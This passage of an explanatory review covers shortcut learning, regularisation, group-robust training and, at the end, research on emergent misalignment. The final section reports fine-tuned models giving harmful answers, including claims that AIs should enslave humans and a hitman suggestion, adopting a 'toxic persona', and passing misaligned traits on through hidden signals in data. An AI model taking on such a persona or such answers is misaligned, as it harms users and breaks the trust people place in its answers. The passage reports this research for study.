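| CelebA | 72.8 | 79.4–82.8 | 57.5 | 70.3–76.7 |
| CivilComments | 60.1 | 67.8–69.9 | 60.7 | 65.6–67.8 |

The averages come from only two random seeds, and the first CelebA result for ERM has a standard deviation of 9.4 points. Still, all four losses outperformed ERM on every dataset.

The theorem doesn't explain these gains, because the networks had more parameters than examples and so could use the shortcut while still equalising the margins. In the made-up problem with private coordinates, every training example scores exactly 1, so a loss that favours uniform margins could leave that solution in place. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that overparameterised models have many uniform-margin solutions, and that another inductive bias must determine which one training finds. Their networks also had weight decay, and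 stronger penalties have other effects.

### When a saturated shortcut helps

A shortcut is saturated once it gives the majority examples large margins. In gradient starvation, this saturation keeps the network from learning other features. But minority examples that the network still misclassifies continue to have large gradients, and the network could learn the core feature from them. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) reports an experiment in which this may have happened.

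They trained small transformers to tell whether the sum of five whole numbers between 0 and 19 is odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest of the five is odd or even, and it agreed with the label in 50%, 70% or 90% of the 16,384 training examples. A run counted as a success if the network, at any of the regular checks during training, classified all of 2,048 test examples correctly, in each of which the shortcut gave the wrong answer. The networks had one or two layers, and each layer had one or two attention heads, the components that combine information from different positions in the input. The success rates over 30 seeds were:

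| Network | Shortcut right in 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

The two-layer networks did better with *fewer* counterexamples. At 90%, they first learned the shortcut and got nearly all the test examples wrong, but many later learned the sum. Among networks with two layers and two heads, the successful ones eventually gave the largest number about 22% of their attention, compared with 62% in the unsuccessful ones. One-layer networks almost always stayed with the shortcut.

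Chou and Hoang's explanation is that once the shortcut is saturated, most of the gradient comes from the minority of examples that contradict it. At the end of training with a 90% shortcut, these examples produced 8.8 times as much gradient per example as the others in networks with one layer and one head. Since the majority was nine times as large, the two groups' total gradients roughly cancelled, which is consistent with those networks being stuck. In networks with two layers and two heads, the ratio averaged 16.8 but varied widely between seeds. They measured these gradients on held-out examples and didn't intervene on them, so the evidence for the mechanism is indirect.

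Imbalance had the same effect in three related tasks, but adding a second layer didn't always help. In one task, the label was the remainder when the sum was divided by 3, and the shortcut was the remainder of the largest number. A network with one layer and one head succeeded in 50% of runs, while no two-layer network succeeded in more than 27%. Some networks also lost the correct rule after finding it.

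These results are consistent with the ones on memorised exceptions because the conditions differ. The network can learn the core feature from the minority examples only while it still gets them wrong. If it can easily memorise them, their gradients vanish as well, and the shortcut stays.

The results also don't show that balancing a dataset like Waterbirds is a mistake. Chou and Hoang didn't test subsampling or reweighting, and their balanced task is unusually hard to start learning, because no single number in the input helps predict whether the sum is odd. The imbalance may have helped partly by giving the networks an easier first step. In a balanced set of bird photographs, the bird's shape still predicts the label directly.

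## Do weight decay, early stopping and other standard regularisers remove shortcuts?

A network can fit its training data and still rely on a shortcut if it memorises the exceptions. Explicit regularisation makes memorising harder. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments on Waterbirds, a strong weight penalty and early stopping helped a great deal, but only when the researchers also changed the training objective. With ordinary training, the weight penalty lowered worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3%, and early stopping lowered it to 6.7%.

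### When the network can't fit everything

The new objective replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group the network currently handles worst:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \max_{g} \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

where *n*_g is the number of training examples in group *g*. This is group-robust training, or group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation). The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with a high loss, and takes each gradient step on the weighted loss. It needs a group label for every training example, though not for new ones.

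Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues used MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Words like "never" are common in the contradictions, so they offer a shortcut. The researchers fine-tuned ResNet-50 on the images and BERT on the sentences. For the strong weight penalty, they raised the usual coefficient of 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. Worst-group accuracies in per cent were:

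| Dataset and regularisation | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group-robust, training | Group-robust, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, default | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong weight penalty | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, default | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong weight penalty | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 |
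| CelebA, early stopping | 14.2 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, default | 99.9 | 65.7 | 99.0 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 78.6 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 77.7 |

With the default settings, both kinds of training fit nearly every example in every group. A network with zero loss on every example minimises both the average loss and the worst-group loss, so the choice of objective should make little difference. It made almost none on CelebA and MultiNLI. The Waterbirds result fits this argument less well, because group-robust training was already 17 points better there.

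A strong penalty or a short training run forces the network to get some examples wrong, and the training objective determines which ones. Suppose a constrained network could misclassify either all 56 waterbirds on land or 5% of the 3,498 landbirds on land (about 175 images). The first option gives an average error of 1.2% and the second 3.6%, so ERM favours the first. But the worst-group error is 100% for the first and 5% for the second, so group-robust training favours the second.

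Average accuracy barely reflects the accuracy lost on minority groups. With ERM and early stopping, the Waterbirds network still scored 93.8% on average, close to what classifying by background alone would score.

Regularisation still helps by narrowing the gap between training and test accuracy within each group, which the objective can't do. Good training accuracy on the minority then carries over to new examples. Some gap remains, and it is widest for small groups. In the group-robust Waterbirds network with the strong penalty, it was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added *C*/√*n*_g to each group's loss, where *n*_g is the number of training examples in the group and *C* is a constant they tuned. This adds 0.134*C* for waterbirds on land and 0.017*C* for landbirds on land, so training concentrates more on the smaller group. Worst-group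 accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

A simpler approach is to sample every group equally often. With regularisation and a wider search over training settings, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds, compared with 63.7% for ERM and 91.4% for group-robust training. On MultiNLI, equal sampling reached 64.8%, slightly below ERM's 66.4%, and group-robust training reached 77.7%. Sampling groups equally doesn't guarantee equal losses, because some groups are harder to fit than others.

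MultiNLI is an exception in other ways too. Early stopping didn't hurt ERM there, perhaps because the network had already fitted 78.6% of its worst training group when training stopped. For BERT, a stronger weight penalty gave worst-group accuracy that was similar to or worse than with no penalty. So even with group labels, a regulariser that works on one task may not work on another.

### Weight decay favours large features

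Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, so it discourages features that require large weights, whether they are shortcuts or the intended features.

A made-up regression problem makes this concrete. The labels are +1 and −1. The core feature always equals the label, while the shortcut has size 5 and its sign matches the label in 95% of cases. A linear model minimises the average squared error plus λ times the sum of its squared weights, and there are enough examples that sampling noise doesn't matter. To contribute 1 to the prediction, the core feature needs a weight of 1 and the shortcut only 0.2, so the core feature costs 25 times as much. Solving for the best weights gives:

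| Penalty λ | Core feature's contribution | Shortcut's contribution | Score of a minority example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | +1.00 (right) |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.31 | +0.35 (right) |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.71 | −0.53 (wrong) |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.62 | −0.58 (wrong) |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.18 | −0.17 (wrong) |

Without a penalty, the model uses only the core feature, because that feature is perfect and the model cannot memorise anything. Adding the penalty makes the model use the shortcut too. If we swap the sizes, so that the core feature has size 5 and the shortcut has size 1, then with a penalty of λ = 1 the core feature contributes 0.94 and the shortcut 0.03.

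Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, proved that a similar rise and fall occurs in linear regression with many features. To measure reliance on the shortcut, they replace the core part of an input with one from an unrelated example, for instance replacing a boat at sea with a truck. They then compute the covariance between the model's output on this mixture and the original label, which here is "boat".

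With more training examples than input dimensions and no penalty, the expected covariance is zero. A small penalty usually lowers the ordinary test loss by limiting how much the model fits label noise, but it also raises the covariance. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, given enough data and some conditions on the core feature, the penalty with the lowest test loss lies in the range where the covariance still rises with the penalty. Tuning weight decay on an i.i.d. test set therefore leads to some reliance on the shortcut.

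At very large penalties the covariance returns to zero, but only because the whole output shrinks. This wouldn't necessarily fix a classifier's errors, because its label depends on the sign of the output. In the made-up problem, the shortcut contributes only 0.18 at λ = 100, but the minority examples are still misclassified.

A feature's size here depends partly on how its parts vary together. Bombari and Mondelli connect a shortcut's simplicity with the largest eigenvalue of its covariance matrix, which is the variance along its most variable direction. Background pixels tend to change together, from blue to green for example, so most of their variation lies in a few directions and a model can use the background with small weights. They tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs of boats and trucks by spreading the background's variation more evenly across directions. With the same weight penalty,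 models then relied less on the background, but their ordinary test loss was higher because the background had helped predict the labels of new images from the same source.

Switching off weight decay wouldn't restore the clean result for λ = 0 in a large network. Bombari and Mondelli analysed a model with a fixed random first layer and a trained output layer with far more parameters than examples. Its predictions approach those of ordinary linear regression with the penalty

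$$\tilde{\lambda} = \frac{2d}{n}\,\frac{\tilde{\mu}^2}{\mu_1^2} + \frac{2d}{\mu_1^2\, p}\,\lambda$$

where 2*d* is the number of input dimensions, *n* the number of examples and *p* the number of trained parameters. The constants μ₁ and μ̃ measure the linear and non-linear parts of the activation function. The first term remains when λ = 0, so the model behaves as if someone had already regularised it. In an experiment with *d* = 400 and *n* = 2,000, the tanh activation gave an effective penalty of about 0.05 and clear reliance on the shortcut. A nearly linear activation gave about 0.005 and almost none. A two-layer ReLU network also relied on the shortcut without weight decay, although the theorem doesn't cover networks that train their first layer.

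### Early stopping and dropout

Early stopping limits how far the parameters can move, without adding a penalty to the loss, and so favours whatever gradient descent learns first. In a dataset where the background is easier to learn than the bird, training stops after the model has learned the background rule but before the exceptions have had much effect. If the bird were easier to learn, early stopping would favour it instead.

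The order in which a network learns features can still help identify a shortcut. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) presents SPARE, a method that looks early in training for examples that share a spurious feature, then gives more weight to those without it. It doesn't need group labels, even for validation, and the paper reports large gains in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and other benchmarks. SPARE relies on the network learning the shortcut before the core feature. If the network learned the core feature first, the method could presumably reduce the weight of the wrong examples.

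Dropout switches off a random fraction *p* of a layer's units at each training step and scales up the rest to compensate. For a linear model with squared error and dropout on its inputs, the expected loss on an example is the usual loss plus

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j (w_j x_j)^2$$

so dropout penalises large contributions from single inputs. Unlike weight decay, it doesn't favour a feature just because someone recorded it in larger units. It encourages the model to spread its prediction over several inputs, but those inputs can all belong to the shortcut. Suppose ten patches of a photograph each predict the label perfectly, and nine of them show the background. The penalty is smallest when every patch contributes a tenth of the prediction, so the bird contributes 10% and the background 90%.

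There is little measured evidence on dropout alone. In a small two-dimensional experiment from *Gradient Starvation*, a network separated two classes using only one coordinate, and adding dropout or weight decay didn't make it use the other. Sagawa and colleagues' BERT network had dropout by default and still got only 65.7% accuracy on its worst group. They didn't compare it with a network without dropout, so we can conclude only that dropout wasn't enough. *Continual Feature Selection* (2022) describes dropout as a well-known way to make a network learn more features, but its authors doubt that simple remedies would work as easily on more complex shortcuts.

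### Augmentation and sharpness-aware training

Data augmentation creates altered copies of training images and keeps their labels. It penalises a network for relying on whatever the alteration changes, so its effect on a shortcut depends on the alteration. For the stars and moons, moving each object to a random position would have broken the link between location and label, but changing the brightness would not.

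Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, compared five augmentation policies, including no augmentation. They measured how well a network's internal representation could support a classifier of the intended label. AugMix gave the best result on each of four image datasets, but training without augmentation was competitive on all but the chest X-rays. Random Erasing, which blanks out a random block of the image, made the representation worse on Waterbirds. The researchers suggest this is because the block is more likely to cover the whole bird than the whole background. MixUp, which blends pairs of images, helped on Waterbirds and CelebA but lowered worst-group accuracy on satellite images from 42% to 30%.

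Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for parameters where the loss stays low even if the parameters change slightly. Each step first moves the parameters a fixed distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and then uses that gradient to update the original parameters. SAM isn't designed to address spurious features, but Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, found that it has a side effect that counteracts gradient starvation.

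Suppose a network's last layer gives an easy feature and a hard feature a weight of 1 each. On an example with label +1, the easy feature has the value 3 and the hard one 0.3, so the margin is 3.3 and the gradient factor 1/(1 + *e*^*m*) is 0.036. With ρ = 0.5, SAM's first step subtracts from each weight in proportion to its feature's value. The weights become 0.50 and 0.95, the margin drops to about 1.8, and the gradient factor rises to 0.143. As a result, the signal that trains the earlier layers roughly doubles for the easy feature and almost quadruples for the hard one.

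Springer and colleagues isolated the two parts of this effect in a toy task with an easy linear feature and a hard spiral one. The larger gradient factor on well-fitted examples and the shift in relative weight towards the hard feature each helped the model learn the spiral. Together they accounted for the whole benefit of a simplified SAM that perturbs only the last layer.

On real images, the researchers trained a simple classifier on each network's representation, using balanced data, and measured how often it got each feature wrong. Training the network with SAM instead of ordinary gradient descent reduced the error on Waterbirds from 11.7% to 7.8% for bird type and from 21.8% to 19.7% for background. On CelebA, the errors for hair colour and gender also fell. SAM therefore improved the representation of both features, including the spurious one. These errors measure how well a new classifier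 could extract each feature from the network. They aren't worst-group accuracies, and they don't establish that the original classifier relied less on the shortcut.

### Limiting the outputs

Spectral decoupling, the method from *Gradient Starvation* that brought gains on Colored MNIST and CelebA, penalises the network's outputs instead of its weights. For labels *y* = ±1 and outputs *ŷ*, the loss is

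$$\sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i \hat{y}_i}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \hat{y}_i^2$$

The reason for this choice becomes clear from the gradient factor αᵢ = 1/(1 + *e*^*m*ᵢ), which shrinks as the example's margin *m*ᵢ grows. With weight decay, and for a network that is approximately linear in its parameters, the vector of these factors changes as

$$\dot{\alpha} = \eta\left(\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} - \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\alpha\, U S^2 U^\top\right)$$

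where *S* contains the strengths of the features and *U* records how much of each feature every example has. The matrix *US*²*U*ᵀ connects examples that share features. Learning a strong feature from some examples therefore lowers the gradient on others too. When the penalty is on the outputs, this matrix cancels and the last term becomes α/λ, so each example's factor follows its own course.

At the end of training, each example then satisfies αᵢ = λ*m*ᵢ, so every example has the same margin regardless of how strong its features are. The margin is about 3.4 for λ = 0.01 and 1.6 for λ = 0.1. In the two-dimensional experiment, the network with this penalty learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates.

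A large network could still reach the target margin on the exceptions by memorising them, as with the other losses that favour uniform margins. The tuning problem from Colored MNIST also came up in *Spectral decoupling allows training transferable neural networks in medical imaging* (2021), where the researchers chose the penalty's four settings for one experiment directly on the test data.

### Learned but underused

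A network with poor worst-group accuracy may still have learned the core feature. Kina and Petersen found that their chest X-ray network had kept diagnostic information that its predictions hardly used. Last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko and colleagues proposed in 2022, can test for this. In a trained network, all the layers except the last turn the image into a list of features, and the last layer adds up those features with learned weights. The method keeps the earlier layers and replaces the last one with a new linear classifier, fitted to held-out data with the same number of examples from every group.

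Izmailov and colleagues found that retraining the last layer of an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 raised its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 68.8% to 91.1%. For a network from group-robust training, the same retraining changed accuracy from 90.6% to 90.0%. Across six image and text datasets, features from group-robust training were at most 1–2 percentage points better after retraining than those from ordinary training (ERM). The researchers conclude that group-robust training succeeds mainly by giving the features better weights in the last layer.

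They used the same test on regularisation. Weight decay often improved the original classifier. On CelebA, training without it gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining, about 5 points below the best setting, but the highest after retraining. Strong weight decay didn't consistently improve the features on the other datasets either, except mainly on the satellite images. Early stopping made little difference. Some weight decay helped ERM here, which seems to conflict with the drop to 21.3% that Sagawa and colleagues saw. The results probably differ because their penalty was strong enough to prevent the network from fitting its training data.

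However, Waterbirds makes feature learning look better than it is, because Izmailov and colleagues' networks had already trained on ImageNet. One such ResNet-50 reached 88.2% when the researchers fitted only a new last layer to balanced Waterbirds data, with no other training on Waterbirds. ConvNeXt, a larger network pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet that includes many of the same bird species, reached 94.0% this way and 94.3% after training on Waterbirds. The networks had therefore largely learned the core feature before they were trained on data containing the shortcut. On CelebA and the satellite images, training on the task itself improved the features more than it did on Waterbirds. A ResNet-50 that started from random parameters wasn't competitive on Waterbirds or the satellite images, so last-layer retraining isn't reliable when a network has to learn the core feature from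 the biased data alone.

### What the successful methods add

The balanced data in last-layer retraining and the group labels in group-robust training both identify cases in which the shortcut and the label disagree, and increase their influence on training. Weight decay doesn't use this information, but other penalties can.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, propose a penalty of this kind, called SCER. It first averages the network's internal representation over each group. The difference between waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water gives a spurious direction, because the label is the same and only the background changes. The difference between waterbirds and landbirds on the same background gives a core direction. The penalty discourages the last layer from aligning with the spurious direction and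 encourages it to align with the core one. In their theoretical analysis, the worst-group error is typically

$$\Phi\left(\tfrac{1}{2}A_{\text{spurious}} - \tfrac{1}{2}A_{\text{core}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and each *A* multiplies the classifier's alignment with a direction by the size of the group difference along it. With values of 1 and 3, for example, the error is about 16%, and halving the spurious term lowers it to about 11%.

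Their comparison covers several recent methods. Worst-group accuracies in per cent for four of them were:

| Dataset | ERM | Group-robust training | ElRep | SCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 78.6 | 88.8 | 91.2 |
| CelebA | 62.6 | 89.0 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| MetaShift (photographs) | 82.6 | 85.6 | 72.1 | 86.7 |
| Colored MNIST | 30.9 | 73.1 | 46.5 | 73.6 |

ElRep, another method from 2025, penalises the norm of the representation that feeds the last layer. It did very well on CelebA but scored 10 points below ERM on MetaShift. Some of the figures come from other papers with different settings, which can change the results a lot. For example, group-robust training scores 78.6% on Waterbirds here, compared with 91.4% in Sagawa and colleagues' wider search. SCER mostly beats the best earlier methods by a point or less.

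Invariance methods use several environments instead of group labels. The best known, invariant risk minimisation (Arjovsky and colleagues, 2019), aims to select features whose relation to the label stays the same in every environment. In Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label better than shape in both training environments, so ERM relies on colour. An invariance method should rely on shape, because colour's reliability differs between the environments while shape's does not. If colour were equally reliable in both, comparing the environments would not show that it is a shortcut.

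All these additions require someone to suspect the shortcut, or at least to collect data in which it varies. Sagawa and colleagues describe their method as a defence against shortcuts specified in advance, though their further experiments suggest that the groups needn't be exactly right. Even methods that train without group labels often use them to choose the training settings. In the comparison by Puli and colleagues, choosing settings this way alone improved ERM by about 15 points on CelebA. SPARE and the example-selection method that Fazla and Hashemi proposed in 2026 use no group labels at all, but both assume that the shortcut is easier to learn than the core feature.

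### Shortcuts nobody chose in advance

The groups are harder to list for large vision-language models, which answer questions about images, because their training data contain very many correlations and there is no single label for a shortcut to predict. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, therefore started with 11,225 multiple-choice questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and human reviewers then looked for errors that a misleading cue could explain, and kept 194. In one example, a person holds an umbrella in visible sunshine, and the model answers that it is raining.

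For each question, the researchers generated ten images with the misleading cue and ten without it. They kept the 124 questions on which at least one of three models was at least 30 points less accurate with the cue. This is better evidence of a shortcut than the original errors, because the cue changes while the correct answer stays the same.

The best of the 15 models tested scored 37.9% on the original 124 questions, below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored between 64% and 85%. The original questions come from GPT-4o's mistakes, which partly explains its own score of 15.3%, and other models may find them hard for similar reasons. On the generated images with misleading cues, the best score was 51.5%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores don't show how current models would do.

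Asking a model to identify possible misleading cues before answering helped. GPT-4o improved from 16.1% to 41.9% on the original questions, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a smaller open model, from 37.9% to 51.6%. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on some of the shortcuts and tested them on others. Accuracies in per cent were:

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, unseen shortcuts | Qwen, ordinary questions | Llama, unseen shortcuts | Llama, ordinary questions |
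|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 81.2 | 41.6 | 73.4 |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4 | 79.8 | 48.8 | 71.2 |
| Original shortcut questions | 45.6 | 81.4 | 59.2 | 66.5 |
| Generated shortcut images | 78.4 | 67.2 | 80.0 | 56.8 |
| Generated shortcut images and ordinary questions | 64.8 | 74.5 | 71.2 | 64.7 |

Training on generated images more than doubled Qwen's accuracy on shortcuts that were absent from its fine-tuning data, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 14 points, and Llama's fell by nearly 17. The test set has only about 25 of the original questions, so the exact gains are uncertain, but they are too large to be noise.

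Yang and colleagues think the models learned a general skill of looking past a dominant cue, and that accuracy on ordinary questions fell because the models had partly relied on such cues. But the models may instead have learned to reject the obvious answer, since the most prominent cue suggests a wrong answer in every shortcut question used for fine-tuning. That rule would also work on unseen shortcuts, and it would fail on ordinary questions where the obvious answer is right. It would be less successful if the training data also included ordinary questions. Adding them recovered about half of the lost accuracy but reduced the gain on shortcuts. Both explanations are consistent with these results.

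## Why do language models sometimes generalise a narrow lesson too widely?

When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned vision-language models on a few shortcuts, the models' answers to ordinary questions also changed. Language models can generalise much further than this from narrow data. In the best-known case, emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples leads to harmful behaviour on unrelated subjects.

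### Insecure code

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an effect first reported in a February 2025 preprint. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered only with code that contained a security flaw, without any comment or warning. After training, the model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests.

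The researchers then asked the model eight open-ended questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They used another language model to score the answers for harm and filter out incoherent ones. About 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. These included claims that AIs should enslave humans and a suggestion of a hitman to a user who was fed up with her husband. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50%.

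Three control experiments help to narrow down the cause. The researchers trained one model in much the same way on secure code, and another to comply with harmful requests. They trained a third on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for a security flaw, for example to use in teaching. None of these models showed similar misalignment.

The third control is the most informative because the model learned to produce the same code in both cases. Unrequested flawed code fits a general rule like "harm the user", but when the user requests it for a security class, it also fits "do what the user asks", which the model already did. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the intent implied by the training examples matters more than their content alone.

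Training on insecure code can cause broader misalignment even in a model that hasn't had the safety training most commercial models go through. A base model, which has only been through pretraining, also gave misaligned answers after it was trained on insecure code. The researchers had to embed their questions in a programming task because this model responded to everything with code. That makes it harder to separate the trained behaviour from the broader one, so the exact rate of misaligned answers means little.

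The 6,000 examples contain no ordinary questions with harmless answers, so nothing in them contradicts the broader lesson. As with the dog detector trained without any examples of cats, the training data fit both a narrow concept and a much wider one.

### Harmless examples

Models can also generalise a harmless lesson too widely. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that a model fine-tuned on archaic names for birds answered unrelated questions as if it were in the nineteenth century. Both "use old bird names" and "write like someone from the nineteenth century" fit such data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) call this kind of result "weird generalization" and treat it as related to emergent misalignment.

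Innocuous examples can also lead to harmful behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) use a dataset of unpopular tastes. For example, a user asks what music the assistant likes, and it answers that it likes out-of-tune recorder solos. Fine-tuning a model on these answers can make it give misaligned answers to other questions.

*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an even less obvious case. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code and had the resulting model generate sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666 or 911, and trained another model on the rest. That model could become misaligned too, so inspecting the examples one by one may not reveal what a model will learn from them.

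### A weight that all domains share

A made-up example illustrates why training might favour the broader lesson. It is not a model of the experiments. Suppose that a language model's tendency to misbehave in some domain, such as coding or medicine, depends on a score

$$s = -4 + g + d, \qquad P(\text{misbehaves}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

where *g* is a general weight that affects every domain and *d* is a weight for that domain alone. Both start at zero, so the model misbehaves 1.8% of the time everywhere. Fine-tuning then has to raise the score in one domain by 4, which brings the rate there to 50%.

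Any *g* and *d* that add up to 4 fit the training data. The narrow solution sets *g* to 0 and *d* to 4, which gives a squared norm of 16. The minimum-norm solution sets both to 2, which gives a squared norm of 8. With the minimum-norm solution, the score in all other domains rises by 2 and the rate of misbehaviour there rises from 1.8% to 12%, although the training data contained nothing from those domains.

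Weight decay favours this sharing, but gradient descent produces the same split without weight decay because every training example changes *g* and *d* by the same amount.

With several training domains, sharing becomes more attractive, because one general weight does the work of many separate ones. Examples of correct behaviour outside the training domain have the opposite effect. If *k* domains must each rise by 4 and *m* others must stay where they are, the minimum-norm solution is

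$$g = \frac{4k}{1+k+m}$$

| Domains trained to misbehave | Domains trained to behave correctly | General weight | Misbehaviour in a domain with no training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 12% |
| 3 | 0 | 3.0 | 27% |
| 10 | 0 | 3.6 | 41% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 6.5% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.8 | 3.9% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.3 | 2.5% |

Correct examples from a single domain don't reduce the general weight to zero. The model can keep some of that weight and learn a negative weight for this domain, just as an image classifier can keep a shortcut and memorise the exceptions. Correct examples from many domains increase the regularisation penalty for such exceptions, which makes the model less likely to carry the error into domains absent from the training data.

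### The narrow solution exists

Real models have no separate weights for "general" and "medical" misbehaviour, but researchers can test whether a narrow solution exists in them and study why training doesn't find it. Soligo and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that a model can learn to misbehave in only one domain if training penalises changes to its behaviour elsewhere. The model can therefore represent the narrow lesson, so something else must explain why training doesn't find it without the penalty.

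They then compared the two solutions and found that the general one had a lower training loss and was less damaged by small disturbances. According to *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a summary of the same work, its loss is still lower after accounting for the norm of the solution. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training from the narrow solution, the model went back to the general one. In the made-up example, gradient descent would also leave the narrow solution if weight decay were on, because sharing gives a smaller weight norm.

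This over-generalisation is an effect of inductive bias, and changing the training settings doesn't seem to reduce it much. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues varied the learning-rate schedule while fine-tuning a Qwen model (an open model from Alibaba) on risky financial advice. They hoped to find a run that fitted the training data equally well but behaved better elsewhere, but the schedule made no meaningful difference. In most of their experiments, misalignment rose as the training loss fell.

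Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured the relation between the narrow and the broad behaviour more precisely. They fine-tuned five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe advice in one domain, such as medicine, and recorded how often each gave unsafe advice there and in other domains, such as do-it-yourself repairs. They then applied the probit transform, which stretches out rates near 0% and 100%, to both numbers. The results fell close to a straight line:

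$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{outside}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{inside}})$$

Here Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform, and the slope β measures how much of the lesson spreads. For each pair of domains, models of different families and sizes lay on roughly the same line. Changing the learning rate or training length mostly moved a model along that line. In the Qwen model examined most closely, varying the strength of weight decay changed the slope by at most 0.13, so weight decay reduced the spread mainly by weakening the lesson itself.

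The made-up example behaves similarly. Since *g* and *d* stay equal, the score outside the domain rises half as much as the score inside, regardless of the length of training or the strength of weight decay. We can't infer from this agreement what happens inside a real network, but the example shows how a regulariser can favour a shared solution without affecting the slope.

The lines are less consistent across models than the main result suggests. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted each model's results from those of the others, the median *R*² (the share of variation the prediction explains) was 0.67 for unsafe advice. For one pair of domains, OLMo's slope was 0.16, while the other models' slopes ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

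### A toxic persona

If the broad solution is the easier one, something in the pretrained model must make it easier. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause in GPT-4o's activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer as it processes text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks these activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of the features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as sarcasm.

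Researchers at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on datasets of wrong answers in areas such as health, law and car maintenance. Each dataset produced broad misalignment, while the matching correct answers did not. Of 2.1 million features, the researchers picked the 1,000 whose activity had increased most after training on wrong answers. They then added each feature to the original model's activations, which is known as steering, and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment.

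The strongest of these responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, so Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and steering away from it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine relate to sarcasm. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, looked for features that fine-tuning had weakened. The one that weakened most seems to represent a helpful assistant, and restoring it lowered misalignment to below 1%.

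Their explanation is similar to the one involving the shared weight. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones. Training on wrong car advice strengthens such a character because this makes the wrong advice more likely, which lowers the training loss. The character's many other behaviours then appear in answers to unrelated questions.

Wang and colleagues found the same effect with reinforcement learning, where a model generates its own answers and training makes highly rewarded ones more likely. They trained o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers or insecure code. The reward is a single number, so it contains far less information than a written example of a bad answer. The model became misaligned anyway, which suggests that the broad behaviour was already easy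 for training to produce. In its written reasoning, it sometimes referred to itself as a different character, such as a "bad boy persona".

A version of o3-mini without safety training became considerably more misaligned than the standard version. In supervised fine-tuning of GPT-4o, safety training made no such difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model's initial behaviour matters more in on-policy training because the model learns from its own answers.

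Broad generalisation from reward can also be useful. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios produced improvements that extended beyond the training domains.

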